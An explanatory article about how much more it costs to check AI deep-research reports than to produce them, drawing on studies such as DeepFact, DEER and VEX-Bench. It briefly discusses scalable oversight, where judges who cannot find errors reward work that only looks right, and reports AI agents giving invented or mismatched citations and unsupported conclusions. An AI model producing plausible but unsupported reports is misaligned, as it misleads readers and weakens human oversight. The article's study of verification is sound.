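# The cost of checking AI research reports compared with the cost of producing them

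## What a research report asserts and what checking it involves

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches for sources, reads many of them over many steps, and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI launched one in February 2025, and Google and Anthropic offer their own. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) claims that its agent works through hundreds of online sources and does in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours.

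That comparison covers only the writing. To find out whether the report is right, a reader has to open the sources, compare them with the sentences that cite them, and sometimes search the literature again. A faster agent doesn't shorten this work. The cost of checking relative to producing therefore matters to anyone who plans to act on such a report, and to researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems.

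### One run, from question to citations

Suppose a doctor asks an AI agent for a report on whether medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) raise the risk of heart disease in adults. The doctor and the report are invented, but the medical literature the report draws on is real.

The agent may first ask the doctor to clarify the question. It then proposes a plan that breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which medicines and heart conditions to include and how many years of use to consider. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit this plan, restrict the agent to certain websites or files, and interrupt the run to change its focus. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a similar, optional review of the plan.

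The system then searches for sources and reads them. Anthropic defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Here, the model runs a search, reads the results, identifies what is still missing and searches again. Some systems divide this work among several agents. Anthropic uses a lead agent that delegates to subagents working in parallel. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a finer division, in which an orchestrator sets search tasks and reader agents extract snippets from the documents, each tagged with its source. An aggregator condenses the snippets for each task into a mini-report. The orchestrator then sets further tasks, or calls a writer agent if it judges the material sufficient or the run has reached its computing limit. A run can therefore end before the agents have read all the relevant studies.

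Agents also keep notes. *DAGent* (2026), a planning method for such systems, instructs the agent to keep a running "Fact Sheet" of key facts, figures and dates with their sources, and to do a review before the final report. By this point, the agent answering the doctor's question is working from a few pages of extracted findings, without most of the original text. A caveat in a study reaches the draft only if the agent copied it into the notes.

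The system writes the draft from these notes. In some designs, citations are attached to the snippets from the start. In Anthropic's design, as the software company ZenML summarises it, a separate citation agent reads the report and the documents after the research has ended and identifies where citations belong. A citation added at this stage may point to a document that matches the sentence but isn't the one the sentence was based on.

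The doctor receives a structured report with links, a list of sources and a history of the agent's activity. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* says a report usually takes minutes, with a limit of 120 minutes. Google Cloud also advises users to verify the citations to make sure the web sources are reputable, and OpenAI's short guide *Deep research* asks them to validate key claims and inspect citations. Checking that a source is reputable is a different task from validating a claim, and neither company specifies how much of either is enough.

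### What there is to check

Checking a report means checking its claims, the sentences that can be true or false and that someone can compare with evidence. This excludes opinions and vague speculation. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to verify such reports, labels a whole sentence contradictory if good evidence contradicts any part of it, and inconclusive if no part is contradicted but some part remains unresolved.

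The simplest claim is a fact taken from one source. The doctor's report might include the sentence "A study published in 2011 found no increase in serious cardiovascular events among adults who used ADHD medication." All the evidence for this claim is in one paper, which the reader can find from the citation.

A synthesis claim describes what several sources show together, and it appears in no single source. One example is "Earlier studies find no added risk, while studies with longer follow-up find a modest one." To check this, the checker needs a list of the studies, with the length of follow-up and result for each. A citation can lead to some of this information, but the agent made the comparison itself.

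Reports also include judgments about the strength of evidence, such as "The evidence for a long-term risk is moderate, because it comes from observational studies." Two competent doctors could agree on every fact about those studies and still disagree about whether the evidence is moderate. To check the sentence, a reader has to know how the researchers ran the studies and which standard for grading evidence applies.

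A report also implicitly asserts that nothing important is missing. A doctor who reads three pages on heart risk will assume that no other study would have changed the answer. If the agent used the 2011 study and missed the later ones, the report has an omission, meaning it left out relevant evidence it should have used. The doctor can't mark an omission as a wrong sentence, because it doesn't appear in the text.

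Not all of these assertions have their own citation. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, sorts claims into six types by where their support is found. Some claims have their own citation. Others rely on a source that appears elsewhere in the same section or in an earlier one. The remaining types are recaps, statements that need no citation, and claims with no identifiable source. A checker who only follows links will skip every uncited claim, and Huang and colleagues note that uncited claims often combine information from several documents.

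### Five levels of checking

Checking a research report can mean anything from clicking a link to doing a new review of a field. It can be divided into five levels, in rough order of difficulty.

1. The source exists. The checker opens the reference and confirms that it is a real document. A paywall or a dead link can leave even this unsettled, and Han and colleagues record such cases as errors, separate from claims that lack support.
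2. The source supports the claim. This is citation support, and the checker has to read the relevant part of one document. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, distinguish full support, partial support and none.
3. The claim holds against the wider literature. This is factuality. Huang and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if at least one source backs all of it and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part, so the checker has to search beyond the report's own references.
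4. The synthesis follows from the evidence. The checker has to keep several sources in view at once and examine the step from them to the conclusion.
5. The coverage is adequate. Fan and colleagues describe this as complete coverage of the topic without major omissions. The checker has to know, or find out, what evidence exists.

Each level generally requires more reading than the one before, but there are exceptions. Comparing one sentence with a dense statistical paper, for example, may take longer than confirming a textbook fact against ten sources. A pass at one level gives little reason to expect a pass at the next.

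A working link shows that a cited document exists, but a document on the right topic may still not support the sentence that cites it. Huang and colleagues discuss an example from SciFact, an older dataset of scientific claims, in which the claim was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The source compared 1,577 post-menopausal patients with 1,513 women from the general population and found no convincing association between common variants of the gene and the disease. A hurried reader would accept that as support, and the claim was labeled "true" in the dataset. But the claim covers the whole gene, not just its common variants. The same abstract reports a rare mutation in 0.7% of the patients and 0.4% of the comparison group. That difference is too uncertain to show an association, but it is not evidence that the gene is harmless.

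A claim can be doubtful even when the source it cites fully supports it. For example, a 2011 study of ADHD medication found no increase in serious cardiovascular events, but newer studies, with longer follow-up and a measure of cumulative exposure, report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A checker who read only the 2011 paper would not learn this. The newer studies also count a broader set of conditions, including high blood pressure, so the narrow claim about serious events may hold while a general claim of cardiovascular safety does not. A checker has to decide whether the studies measured the same thing before deciding whether they conflict.

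True sentences can also lead to a false conclusion. The report could correctly describe five small studies that found no risk and one large study that found some, then conclude that the medicines are safe because the count is five to one. The error is in how it weighs the studies. Huang and colleagues sort the errors in such reports by the stage at which they arise: collection (an invented reference), analysis (a reversal of cause and effect) and generalisation (a dropped qualifier). Opening the links is enough to find an invented reference, but not to find a conclusion that goes beyond what the studies support.

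Coverage is another separate issue. If the run hit its computing limit before the agent found the newer studies, "no added risk" would follow from everything in the report but would still mislead the doctor.

A citation that fails a check is no better a guide to whether the claim is true than one that passes. A true claim can carry the wrong citation, so a checker who finds a bad citation learns very little about the claim. If 90% of a report's citations hold up, that doesn't mean 90% of the report is true.

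### Production cost, checking cost and the cost ratio

Production cost is the time and money that it takes to generate a report. Checking cost is the time and money that it takes to reach a stated level of confidence that the report is right. The cost ratio divides one by the other, with both in the same unit:

cost ratio = checking cost ÷ production cost

Suppose the doctor's invented report contains 200 checkable claims, a convenient figure that is, if anything, low for a long report. Han and colleagues' annotators extracted 728 claims from two reports, splitting any sentence that held more than one. Fan and colleagues counted pairs of a claim and its cited source, and found averages of about 25 to 117 per report across four commercial systems. That count omits uncited claims and counts a claim twice if it has two sources. Huang and colleagues refer to hundreds of verifiable statements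 in a single report.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent took 20 minutes. A checker who spends one minute per claim opening links needs 200 minutes, 10 times as long as the agent. A checker who spends six minutes per claim reading the source needs 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, which is 60 times as long. If the run cost $5 and the checker earns $50 an hour, those 20 hours cost $1,000, or 200 times as much as the run. The ratio is higher in money than in time because a minute of the checker's time costs more than a minute of the agent's.

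The ratios of 10 and 60 are for the same report and use the same unit. They differ because after 200 minutes the checker knows only that the sources exist, while after 20 hours the checker also has a view on whether they support the claims. A checking time is therefore meaningless without a stated confidence level, since someone who accepts the report unread spends no time checking. A usable statement would be "95% confident that at most 4 of the 200 claims lack support in their sources", which specifies the level of checking, the number of errors the reader will tolerate, and the probability.

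Another reader might want the same assurance about factuality, which takes much more work, or might care only about the claims the conclusion depends on. Huang and colleagues score importance from 1 to 5 and reserve the top score for "backbone" claims, whose removal would break the report's main argument. Even checking all 200 claims doesn't bring certainty, since experts miss errors within their own specialties. The level of confidence a check provides depends on the checker's accuracy as well as the hours spent.

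This is a small version of a general problem in AI safety. Scalable oversight refers to methods for using limited human judgment to supervise AI systems whose output people cannot fully evaluate unaided. Developers rely partly on human judgments of AI systems' work when they train and deploy those systems, and judges who cannot find the errors will reward work that only looks right. A research report makes a good test case because the text is ordinary prose and many of its sources are open to anyone. The doctor could check almost any one of the 200 claims but would not have time to check them all. Most proposals use other AI systems to help the human. In debate, for example, two systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. Such help is useful if it lets the human reach the same confidence in less time, or greater confidence in the same time.

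## Why a synthesis can cost more to check than to produce

### What a run costs

Google publishes cost estimates for the two research agents it offers to developers. A typical run of the standard agent, Deep Research, makes about 80 searches and costs $1 to $3. Deep Research Max, which Google recommends for exhaustive work such as due diligence, makes up to about 160 searches and costs $3 to $7. Most runs finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is 60 minutes. In *Google Gemini Deep Research Costs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer complains of paying around $200 a day for about 80 runs of an earlier version, or about $2.50 a run, which is consistent with these estimates.

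The price of a run is harder to determine for OpenAI. According to OpenAI, developers control the cost of a run mainly by capping the number of tool calls, such as web searches. OpenAI's *o3-deep-research* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At those rates, a run with the token counts that Google gives for its standard agent would cost roughly $3.60 to $4, before any search fees. That figure is probably out of date, because *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, scheduled the model's shutdown for July 23, 2026. Some ChatGPT plans include a fixed number of runs per month, so subscribers pay nothing extra for another report until they reach that limit.

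The doctor's invented run, at 20 minutes and $5, is therefore realistic, but these prices are for any report, good or bad. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) cite a more ambitious system, The AI Scientist, which runs its own experiments and writes a complete paper for under $15. They add that a substantial fraction of its experiments fail because of coding errors. The $15 does not cover finding out which papers are affected.

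### A model of the checking cost

A simple model splits the cost of that work into three parts:

checking cost = N × (locate + read + judge) + D + O

N is the number of claims. For each, the checker must find the evidence, read it, and judge whether it supports the claim. D is the cost of checking how the claims depend on each other, for example whether a conclusion follows from the five findings before it. O is the cost of looking for omissions.

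The table applies this to the doctor's report, using only invented figures. Of the earlier six minutes per claim, one goes to locating the evidence, four to reading it and one to judging it. The report is assumed to draw 20 conclusions, each resting on five other claims.

| Part of the cost | Invented figure | What makes it grow | What a later reader can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 200 claims × 6 minutes = 1,200 minutes | The number of claims, and of sources per claim | A record of which passage supports which claim |
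| Dependencies (D) | 100 links × 3 minutes = 300 minutes | The number of findings behind each conclusion | A list of the links, though readers may weigh the evidence differently |
| Omissions (O) | 300 minutes | The size of the literature | The search results, until new studies appear |

The total is 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours, which is 90 times as long as the run. At $50 an hour it comes to $1,500, or 300 times the price of the run.

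More sources mean more reading for both the agent and the checker, but the burden is much greater for the checker. A typical run of Google's standard agent takes in about 250,000 tokens, and a run of Max about 900,000. Google estimates that 50 to 70% of these are cached, meaning that the model processed the same text earlier in the run, so the rest is a rough measure of the new text. If 100 tokens make about 75 English words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need four to six hours to read the new text from a standard run, and 13 to 23 hours for Max. The agent's extra reading adds $2 to $4 to the bill. A checker can check the citations without reading everything the agent read, but would have to read it all to learn what the agent read and then ignored.

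The work of checking studies against each other can grow faster than the number of studies. Five studies give 10 pairs to compare, 10 give 45, and 40 give 780. A checker can avoid most of these comparisons by listing each study's follow-up length, outcome and result in one table, so that the work grows only in proportion to the number of studies. This shortcut works only if the studies measured comparable things, and not all of the ADHD studies did.

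The work of looking for omissions depends mainly on how much has been written about the question. A report with 10 sources requires about as much searching as one with 100 sources on the same question.

Product improvements can therefore widen the gap. In *Deep Research Max*, Google's announcement of the current agents, Haas and Tadepalli (2026) claim that the standard agent is faster and cheaper than the December 2025 version, and that Max consults significantly more sources than that version did. Both changes are good for the user, but the cheaper agent lowers the production cost while the additional sources give the checker more to read.

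The model so far covers a single reader. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, a position paper about AI-written science, points out that an author does the work of structuring an argument once, while everyone who checks it has to do more work. If the doctor passes the report to four colleagues and all five check it independently, they spend 150 hours on a document that took 20 minutes to make. They could share one set of notes, but then four of them would be trusting the fifth. OpenAI advises users to re-check a report's citations before sharing it externally, which adds another round of checking. Running the agent again also adds a round, because it may write different sentences from different sources, and the old notes would then cover only part of the new text.

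Ma extends this to whole fields. A research community can filter the documents it receives only while its members have enough time to check them all. Ma's example is the preprint server arXiv. In October 2025, its computer science section began to require that survey articles pass peer review elsewhere before it would accept them, because AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. Survey articles are similar to research reports, and arXiv's requirement shifted the work of checking them to journals and conferences.

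### Why a short answer is cheaper to check

For some search tasks, checking an answer takes less work than finding it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with short answers. In one, an agent has to identify a video game released in 1992 from clues about its series: a famous record book featured the first game, the third inspired a later sequel, and the fifth was the first to have a Chinese dub. The agent may have to search through many games to find the right one. To check a proposed game, it only has to look up the release year and each clue, and it can stop at the first one that fails.

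Zeng and colleagues had the same models answer questions and check answers, changing only the instructions, and counted the tool calls each task took. They used three sets of questions: BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are very hard to find; BrowseComp-zh, its Chinese counterpart; and GAIA, a more general test for AI assistants.

| Questions | Model | Calls to find an answer | Calls to check one | Checking ÷ finding |
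|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 0.24 |
| BrowseComp | Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 0.35 |
| BrowseComp | K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 0.40 |
| BrowseComp-zh | GLM-4.5 | 48.3 | 9.0 | 0.19 |
| BrowseComp-zh | Qwen3-2507 | 18.8 | 9.7 | 0.52 |
| BrowseComp-zh | K2 | 38.2 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.5 | 17.4 | 10.6 | 0.61 |
| GAIA | Qwen3-2507 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 0.81 |
| GAIA | K2 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.94 |

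Checking took fewer calls than finding an answer in every case. The saving was very small for K2 on GAIA, where finding an answer took only about six calls. On BrowseComp, it was large enough to change how a developer should allocate computing power. GLM-4.5 answered 35.7% of the questions correctly when it made eight attempts at each and took the most common answer. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 raised this to 40.8% but took about 560 more calls. Using a checker to weigh the original eight attempts raised it to 45% with about 100 more calls. The sample was only 100 questions, but the direction of the result is clear. The number of calls measures only effort, and a checker can work quickly and still approve a wrong answer.

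The ratios in the table are all below 1, while those for the doctor's report ranged from 10 to 300. Some of the difference comes from the units, but more of it comes from the task. The video game question gives a handful of conditions, and any game that meets them all is correct. The checker can therefore ignore how the agent found the game, and a longer search doesn't add conditions to check.

A research report comes with no such list. It is right if its claims are right, its conclusions follow from them, and it leaves out nothing important. The only way to check for omissions is to search again, because the report doesn't mention the documents it missed. Checking takes more work than producing when a few conditions, known in advance, no longer settle whether the output is right, and the checker has to repeat much of the search. Zeng and colleagues give a similar example from software, where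 writing a program may be fairly easy but showing that it has no security holes can take a full audit. The sentence "no later study found a higher risk" is the same kind of claim, because it also says that something does not exist.

Within a single report, some claims can be easier to check than to produce and others harder. A fact taken from one cited source is easy to check, like a short answer. A synthesis claim about studies with longer follow-up is harder to check because it covers every study of that kind, including any the agent missed.

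Length adds to the effect. Checking each of the 200 claims with a single search would already take more searches than the 80 or so in a typical run. At 5.8 calls per claim, the lowest checking figure in the table, the total would be 1,160 calls, more than 14 times as many as the run. This total is at the upper end, because one search can give the agent material for several claims, and a checker can avoid some of the calls by grouping the claims by source.

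### A measured ratio, for a different kind of text

Few studies put a price on both producing and checking a text. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind DeepFact, do so for misinformation in *VEX-Bench*. They had seven language models write 5,880 false or misleading news articles on topics such as health, finance and politics, using seven methods of getting a model to comply. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search then fact-checked the articles.

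An article by Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost an average of 1.38 US cents to generate and 17.89 cents to check, a ratio of 13. Across all seven models, the ratio was 12.4. It was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 3.6. For the two cheapest generators, Qwen3.5-Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, it was 147 and 169.

The ratios are high mostly because the articles were cheap to write. Checking an article cost between 15 and 22 cents, whichever model had written it, while generating one cost between 0.13 and 4.34 cents. Grok's ratio of 169 was 13 times that of Sonnet 4.5, but its articles cost only about a fifth more to check and less than a tenth as much to write.

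Huang, Wu and colleagues took the generation costs from the models' billing data, but they estimated the fact-checking costs from the length of the agent's transcripts and a fee of 2.5 cents per search. Search fees made up about two-thirds of the estimated checking cost. Even without these fees, the checker's tokens cost 4.6 times as much as generating the Sonnet 4.5 articles.

These numbers don't transfer to research reports. The models invented their articles or distorted one that the researchers supplied, so they did no research, whereas a deep research agent runs dozens of searches before it writes. Those searches raise the production cost from about a cent to a dollar or more, which should lower the ratio. A research report also contains far more claims than a news article, which raises the ratio. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger, so the cost of running automated checkers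 on research reports needs to be measured separately. Spending the 18 cents also didn't always produce a verdict, because the agent could search only public information and some of the claims would have needed an expert or private data to resolve.

### How prose adds to the cost

Ma argues that reports take effort to check partly because they are written in prose. In this account, an author has in mind something like a graph, in which evidence supports claims, claims support other claims, and assumptions and limitations attach to particular points. Prose reduces the graph to a single reading order. Words like "therefore" suggest links without specifying them, and the author leaves out assumptions that seem obvious. The author may also mention a limitation in one paragraph without connecting it to the claims it affects. A reader has to rebuild the graph before checking the argument.

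The doctor's report could contain this kind of problem. Suppose page two mentions that most of the studies followed patients for less than two years, and page five concludes that long-term use is safe. Each sentence cites a source that supports it. A reader would notice the error only by connecting the two pages, and nothing in the text marks the connection.

AI-written text may be worse in this respect. Ma suggests that an author who leaves the writing to an AI system may skip the structuring, so the checker is trying to recover a graph that never existed. This seems too strong for research agents that keep organised notes or tag each snippet with its source, because some of the structure exists during the run but isn't passed on to the reader. Ma's description fits better when a system adds citations after the draft.

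The cost model gives a rough idea of how much of the problem this explains. A complete map of the argument would mainly save the time spent locating evidence and tracing dependencies, which take 200 and 300 minutes in the invented example, or 28% of the total. Even if the map removed both entirely, 1,300 minutes would remain, 65 times the length of the run, because the checker would still have to read the sources, judge them and look for missing ones. The map would save a larger share of the time on a report with long chains of reasoning and a smaller share on a list of separate facts. Ma accepts that the saving is a hypothesis nobody has fully tested, and proposes that authors record the argument's structure alongside the prose.

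Ma gives two reasons to doubt that better models, by making fewer errors and checking with less effort, will solve the problem without any change to the document. First, paper mills and careless authors can keep using poor systems for as long as plausible text gets through. This matters to a journal, which can't choose who submits to it, but much less to a doctor who can choose a good agent. Second, a better generator lets one person produce many more documents, but someone still has to apply a better checker to each document separately, and checking a complex claim is harder to divide into parallel tasks than generating text.

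That second argument is only partly convincing. Checking whether 200 sources support 200 claims is easy to divide, since 200 agents can each take one, so the reply is probably right that cheaper models will make this part of the checking cheaper. Checking a synthesis claim is harder to divide because somebody has to see the studies together. Ma also cites research showing that language models can't reliably find errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback, but that research dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

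A fall in both costs would not necessarily lower the ratio, either. If generating and checking each took a tenth of the time and money they take now, the ratio would stay the same, and if the cost of generating fell faster, it would rise. The doctor might not mind, because the hours and dollars matter more to one reader than the ratio does. The ratio matters a great deal to a journal, or to anyone else who receives more documents as production costs fall.

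The reply also holds only if a model does the checking. A better model doesn't help the doctor read the sources any faster. Cheaper models save the doctor time only when the doctor can accept an automated verdict without repeating the work, which depends on how often such verdicts are wrong.

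## How long experts take and how often they are right

People usually judge an automated checker by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, so the experts' accuracy matters. In the first stage of the DeepFact study, Huang and colleagues had specialists check claims in AI research reports on their own, before seeing any verdict from an AI checker. The researchers mixed in claims whose answers they already knew, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of those correctly.

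### Who the specialists were and what they checked

The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each chose three reports and the test set contains 15, so there were probably five specialists. All had published peer-reviewed work as first authors in the area they checked and had reviewed papers in it. Huang and colleagues recruited students rather than professors because senior researchers in their pilot had strong, broad expertise but often paid less attention to fine details.

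Each specialist picked two or three narrow subtopics and wrote six research questions about them. A question had to call for several sources and have an answer in the public literature, which excluded predictions, opinions and proposals for new experiments. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then generated requests for missing details, which the researchers used to make the questions more specific. Three agents wrote two reports each: OpenAI's deep research agent, Google's, and OpenDeepResearch, which ran on the open model Qwen-32B. The specialist kept the report from each agent's pair that they felt most confident checking.

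These conditions make the checker's job easier. The doctor in the running example has one report, on a question that came up in practice, and can't swap it for an easier one.

Huang and colleagues gave the specialists about 40 claims per report, favouring those that mattered to the argument or that an automated checker doubted. For each claim, the specialist decided whether the wider literature supported it, contradicted it or left it unresolved, and stated how confident they were. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, adjusted for region and above the local wage for research assistants. The specialists knew they had to pass hidden tests in the batches to receive full pay, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result.

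### Claims with known answers

Huang and colleagues call their hidden test claims "micro-gold" claims. The supported claims are sentences with a citation and a narrow scope, such as a single statistic. A language model compared each sentence with its source, and a person then confirmed the match. The researchers made the unsupported claims by altering real sentences from the reports to introduce an error. This takes little work because they only have to confirm that their change made the sentence wrong, without searching the literature to find out whether the original was right.

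In one sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil, the researchers swapped a 2025 paper and a 2012 paper, so that each was credited with the other's finding. In another sentence on the same subject, they changed the number of resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third sentence described a study of 245 people learning languages with Duolingo, in which grit was one of several factors linked to better listening scores. The researchers changed it to make grit the primary factor, with little influence from motivation or age.

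All three altered sentences stay on topic and sound reasonable. A checker with general knowledge of the field could easily accept the swapped papers and would have to open at least one of them to be sure.

Hidden claims made up about a quarter of what the specialists checked. Huang and colleagues report a ratio of one supported hidden claim to four unsupported ones, but the ratio in the finished test set is closer to one to five, since 120 of its 143 hidden claims contain planted errors and 23 do not.

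About a month after the checking ended, the researchers showed the specialists the hidden claims and explained how they had made them. The specialists agreed with the intended answer in all but one of 143 cases (99.3%). Mistakes in the answer key therefore don't explain the low score, although the specialists had little reason to defend a sentence once they had learned how it was altered.

### What the 60.8% figure measures

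The specialists judged 87 of 143 claims correctly (60.8%), despite reporting high confidence in their verdicts. An expert's confidence is therefore not enough to settle a claim. Chance alone could move the score by about eight percentage points either way, and the uncertainty is larger than that because so few people produced all the verdicts.

The figure measures accuracy, which counts both the errors a checker flags and the correct claims the checker accepts. It is therefore different from the detection rate, the share of errors that a checker flags. The total of 87 correct verdicts is not enough to calculate the specialists' detection rate, but it does limit the possible range. If they accepted all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. If they rejected all 23, they caught 87, or 73%.

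The detection rate was therefore between 53% and 73%. It was probably nearer 53%, because the supported claims were narrow and came with a citation, which should have made them easy to accept. This calculation assumes that specialists got credit for marking a planted error as either contradicted or unresolved. Huang and colleagues merge those two labels when they score automated checkers.

The mix of claims also affects accuracy. Planted errors made up 84% of the hidden claims, far more than in a normal report. Excluding planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported, which is probably still higher than in a whole report because the sample favoured doubtful claims. The table shows three ways the specialists could have reached 87 correct verdicts, and the accuracy the same performance would give if 27% of the claims were wrong.

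| Supported claims accepted | Planted errors caught | Detection rate | Accuracy if 27% of claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 of 23 | 64 of 120 | 53% | 87% |
| 18 of 23 | 69 of 120 | 58% | 73% |
| 12 of 23 | 75 of 120 | 63% | 55% |

The same specialists could be right about 87% of the claims in a more ordinary sample and still miss nearly half of the errors, because most claims in such a sample are true and accepting them counts as correct. A checker who accepted every claim without reading it would score 73% on that sample and 16% on the hidden claims. Rejecting every hidden claim would score 84%, which is 23 points higher than the specialists scored.

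The detection rate is more useful to a reader who relies on the report. If 20 of the 200 claims in the doctor's invented report are wrong, a specialist who checks every claim and detects 53% to 73% of errors would miss between five and nine of them.

That estimate assumes the report's own errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones. Huang and colleagues modelled the planted errors on mistakes they had seen agents make, and a real mistake from their study looks similar. One report claimed that positive emotions such as hope went with higher student engagement while negative emotions reduced it. The paper it cited found a strong correlation but treated all the emotions as a single measure, so it couldn't support the contrast. It is still unclear whether real errors are easier or harder to catch on average.

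Huang and colleagues call their result "the 60% ceiling", but "ceiling" is too strong a word. The same people reached 90.9% on the same claims after three more rounds in which they reviewed AI checkers' verdicts and evidence. The lower figure is for PhD students working unaided for a limited time. They might have done better with more time. Experienced researchers might also have done better, and the pilot's remark about senior researchers is too informal to rule that out.

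### How many hours the checking took

Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours to label 944 claims from 20 reports (the 15 already described and five on computer science). That is roughly 25 minutes per claim, or 20 hours per report, with an average of 47 claims in each report.

These hours cover all four rounds, including those in which the experts reviewed AI verdicts. On the 15 test reports, the unassisted round took 65.5% of the experts' time. If the same share applies to all 20 reports, that round took about 262 hours, or 17 minutes per claim. The table applies both rates to the invented report, which has 200 claims and took an agent 20 minutes and $5 to produce. The wage is again an invented $50 an hour.

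| | Unassisted round only | All four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time per claim | 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Time for 200 claims | 56 hours | 85 hours |
| Cost ratio in time | about 170 | about 250 |
| Cost at $50 an hour | about $2,800 | about $4,200 |
| Cost ratio in money | about 560 | about 850 |
| Accuracy on hidden claims | 60.8% | 90.9% |

At the $30 an hour the specialists earned, 85 hours would cost about $2,500, still 500 times the price of the run. The six minutes per claim assumed earlier for the doctor's report covered only checking whether the cited source supported the claim. The specialists checked whether each claim was true, which took about three to four times as long.

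These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- The total of 400 hours is a minimum, and it combines the time of the outside specialists with that of in-house annotators, who may have worked at a different speed.
- The computer science reports may have needed a different share of time in the unassisted round.
- The sampled claims were more important and more doubtful than average. If they also took longer, the estimate is too high for a whole report.
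- The calculation multiplies the time per claim by 200. A checker reads the report only once and can use one source for several claims, which would lower the total. Fatigue would raise it.
- The specialists were working on their own topics. A less specialised reader would probably need longer.

The estimates also leave out the work of searching for studies that the report missed. The specialists were not asked to do this and judged only the sentences in front of them.

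A few hard claims may take up much of the checking time, which would reconcile the 25-minute average with Huang and colleagues' remark that a single hard claim can take hours. Suppose that 10 of the 200 claims need three hours each. They would take 30 of the 85 hours, and the other 190 would average about 17 minutes. A checker who spent at most 25 minutes on each claim would settle most of the report but leave those 10 unresolved. If they were synthesis claims that the conclusion depended on, the checker would have spent about 59 hours without finding out whether the conclusion was right.

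The hours also measure only how long the specialists worked before they decided, not how long it takes to reach a correct verdict. In the unassisted round, many of those decisions were wrong. To find out how much time a given level of accuracy takes, researchers would have to give similar checkers different amounts of time and compare their detection rates.

### Mismatched expertise, fatigue and second opinions

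Before recruiting the specialists, Huang and colleagues ran a pilot with in-house annotators. One problem was that expertise was very narrow. Some annotators specialised in training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Others worked on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Outsiders would probably consider both groups experts on language models, but annotators who checked a report on the other group's topic were often slower and made more errors. Even people who had once worked on a topic found it harder to check after moving to another area, because they no longer knew the latest papers.

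This makes a suitable checker hard to find. The doctor's question about ADHD medicines and heart disease involves psychiatry, cardiology and the statistics of long observational studies. A cardiologist might recognise a badly described heart condition but miss a flaw in how a study measured years of medication use. Hiring a specialist for each part would cost more, and someone would still have to judge conclusions that draw on all three.

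Another part of the DeepFact study shows that expertise matters even after someone else has found the evidence. Huang and colleagues took 17 disputed claims from SciFact, the older dataset of scientific claims, and assigned each to an expert in the closest available field. The experts saw two explanations, each with an abstract, and did not know which came from the dataset and which from an AI checker. For seven of the 17 claims, they weren't confident enough to choose, even though they had almost no searching to do. The sample is small and consists only of disputed cases.

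Fatigue was the other problem in the pilot. Annotators concentrated well on the first several claims, then did worse as the session went on. Checking a report means making hundreds of decisions and repeatedly switching between papers, methods and parts of the argument. For the main study, the researchers reduced the number of claims and built an interface that let annotators jump from a claim to its place in the report, save their progress and finish later. Someone who checks a report from start to finish is likely to be most tired at the conclusion, so it makes sense to start with the claims that matter most.

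Huang and colleagues describe mismatch and fatigue without giving figures for either. Both effects are plausible, but we can't tell from the pilot how many more errors a tired or mismatched checker would miss.

People often deal with unreliable checkers by hiring two. Suppose that each catches 55% of errors, an invented figure within the range above, and that they miss errors independently. Both would then miss 45% × 45%, or about 20%, of the errors, so together they would catch about 80%. This would be a large improvement for twice the cost, although two checkers would also raise more false alarms.

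In the pilot, second annotators often did not work independently. If the topic was slightly outside their field, they frequently deferred to the first annotator or settled on the same superficial reading. If the second annotator always agreed with the first, the pair would catch 55% of errors, the same as one annotator alone. A reader who took their perfect agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the verdicts more, even though the second check had not improved them.

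Hiding the first verdict from the second checker would prevent deference, but it wouldn't stop both from reading the report in the same superficial way, or help if only one person knows the topic well enough. The argument against second opinions is therefore strongest for very specialised reports. If several people could competently check a report, a second opinion may be worth the money, and the pilot doesn't show otherwise.

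Expert labels in ExpertQA, an older dataset, have similar weaknesses. The dataset contains answers written by language models, with an expert's verdict on each sentence. DeepFact's automated checker disagreed with many of the verdicts recorded as definite. Huang and colleagues had other experts reassess 30 of these disagreements without seeing either verdict, and these experts agreed with the checker on 28. They reassessed only labels that the checker had disputed, so the result doesn't mean that most ExpertQA labels are wrong. They could also use language models, which might have led them to the same mistakes as the checker.

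### Checking during a literature review

The DeepFact specialists each checked a finished report, but researchers who use AI for their own literature reviews also have to check its work along the way. For *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight people from computer science, biology, English and political science who use AI in their research writing. The study found that researchers check the AI's work at three points in a cycle. They confirm first that the papers it suggests fit their topic, then that its summaries match the papers, and finally that its redrafting has not changed the meaning. One biologist described pasting the titles of papers ChatGPT suggested into Google Scholar to see whether they were real, and said of the output, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't."

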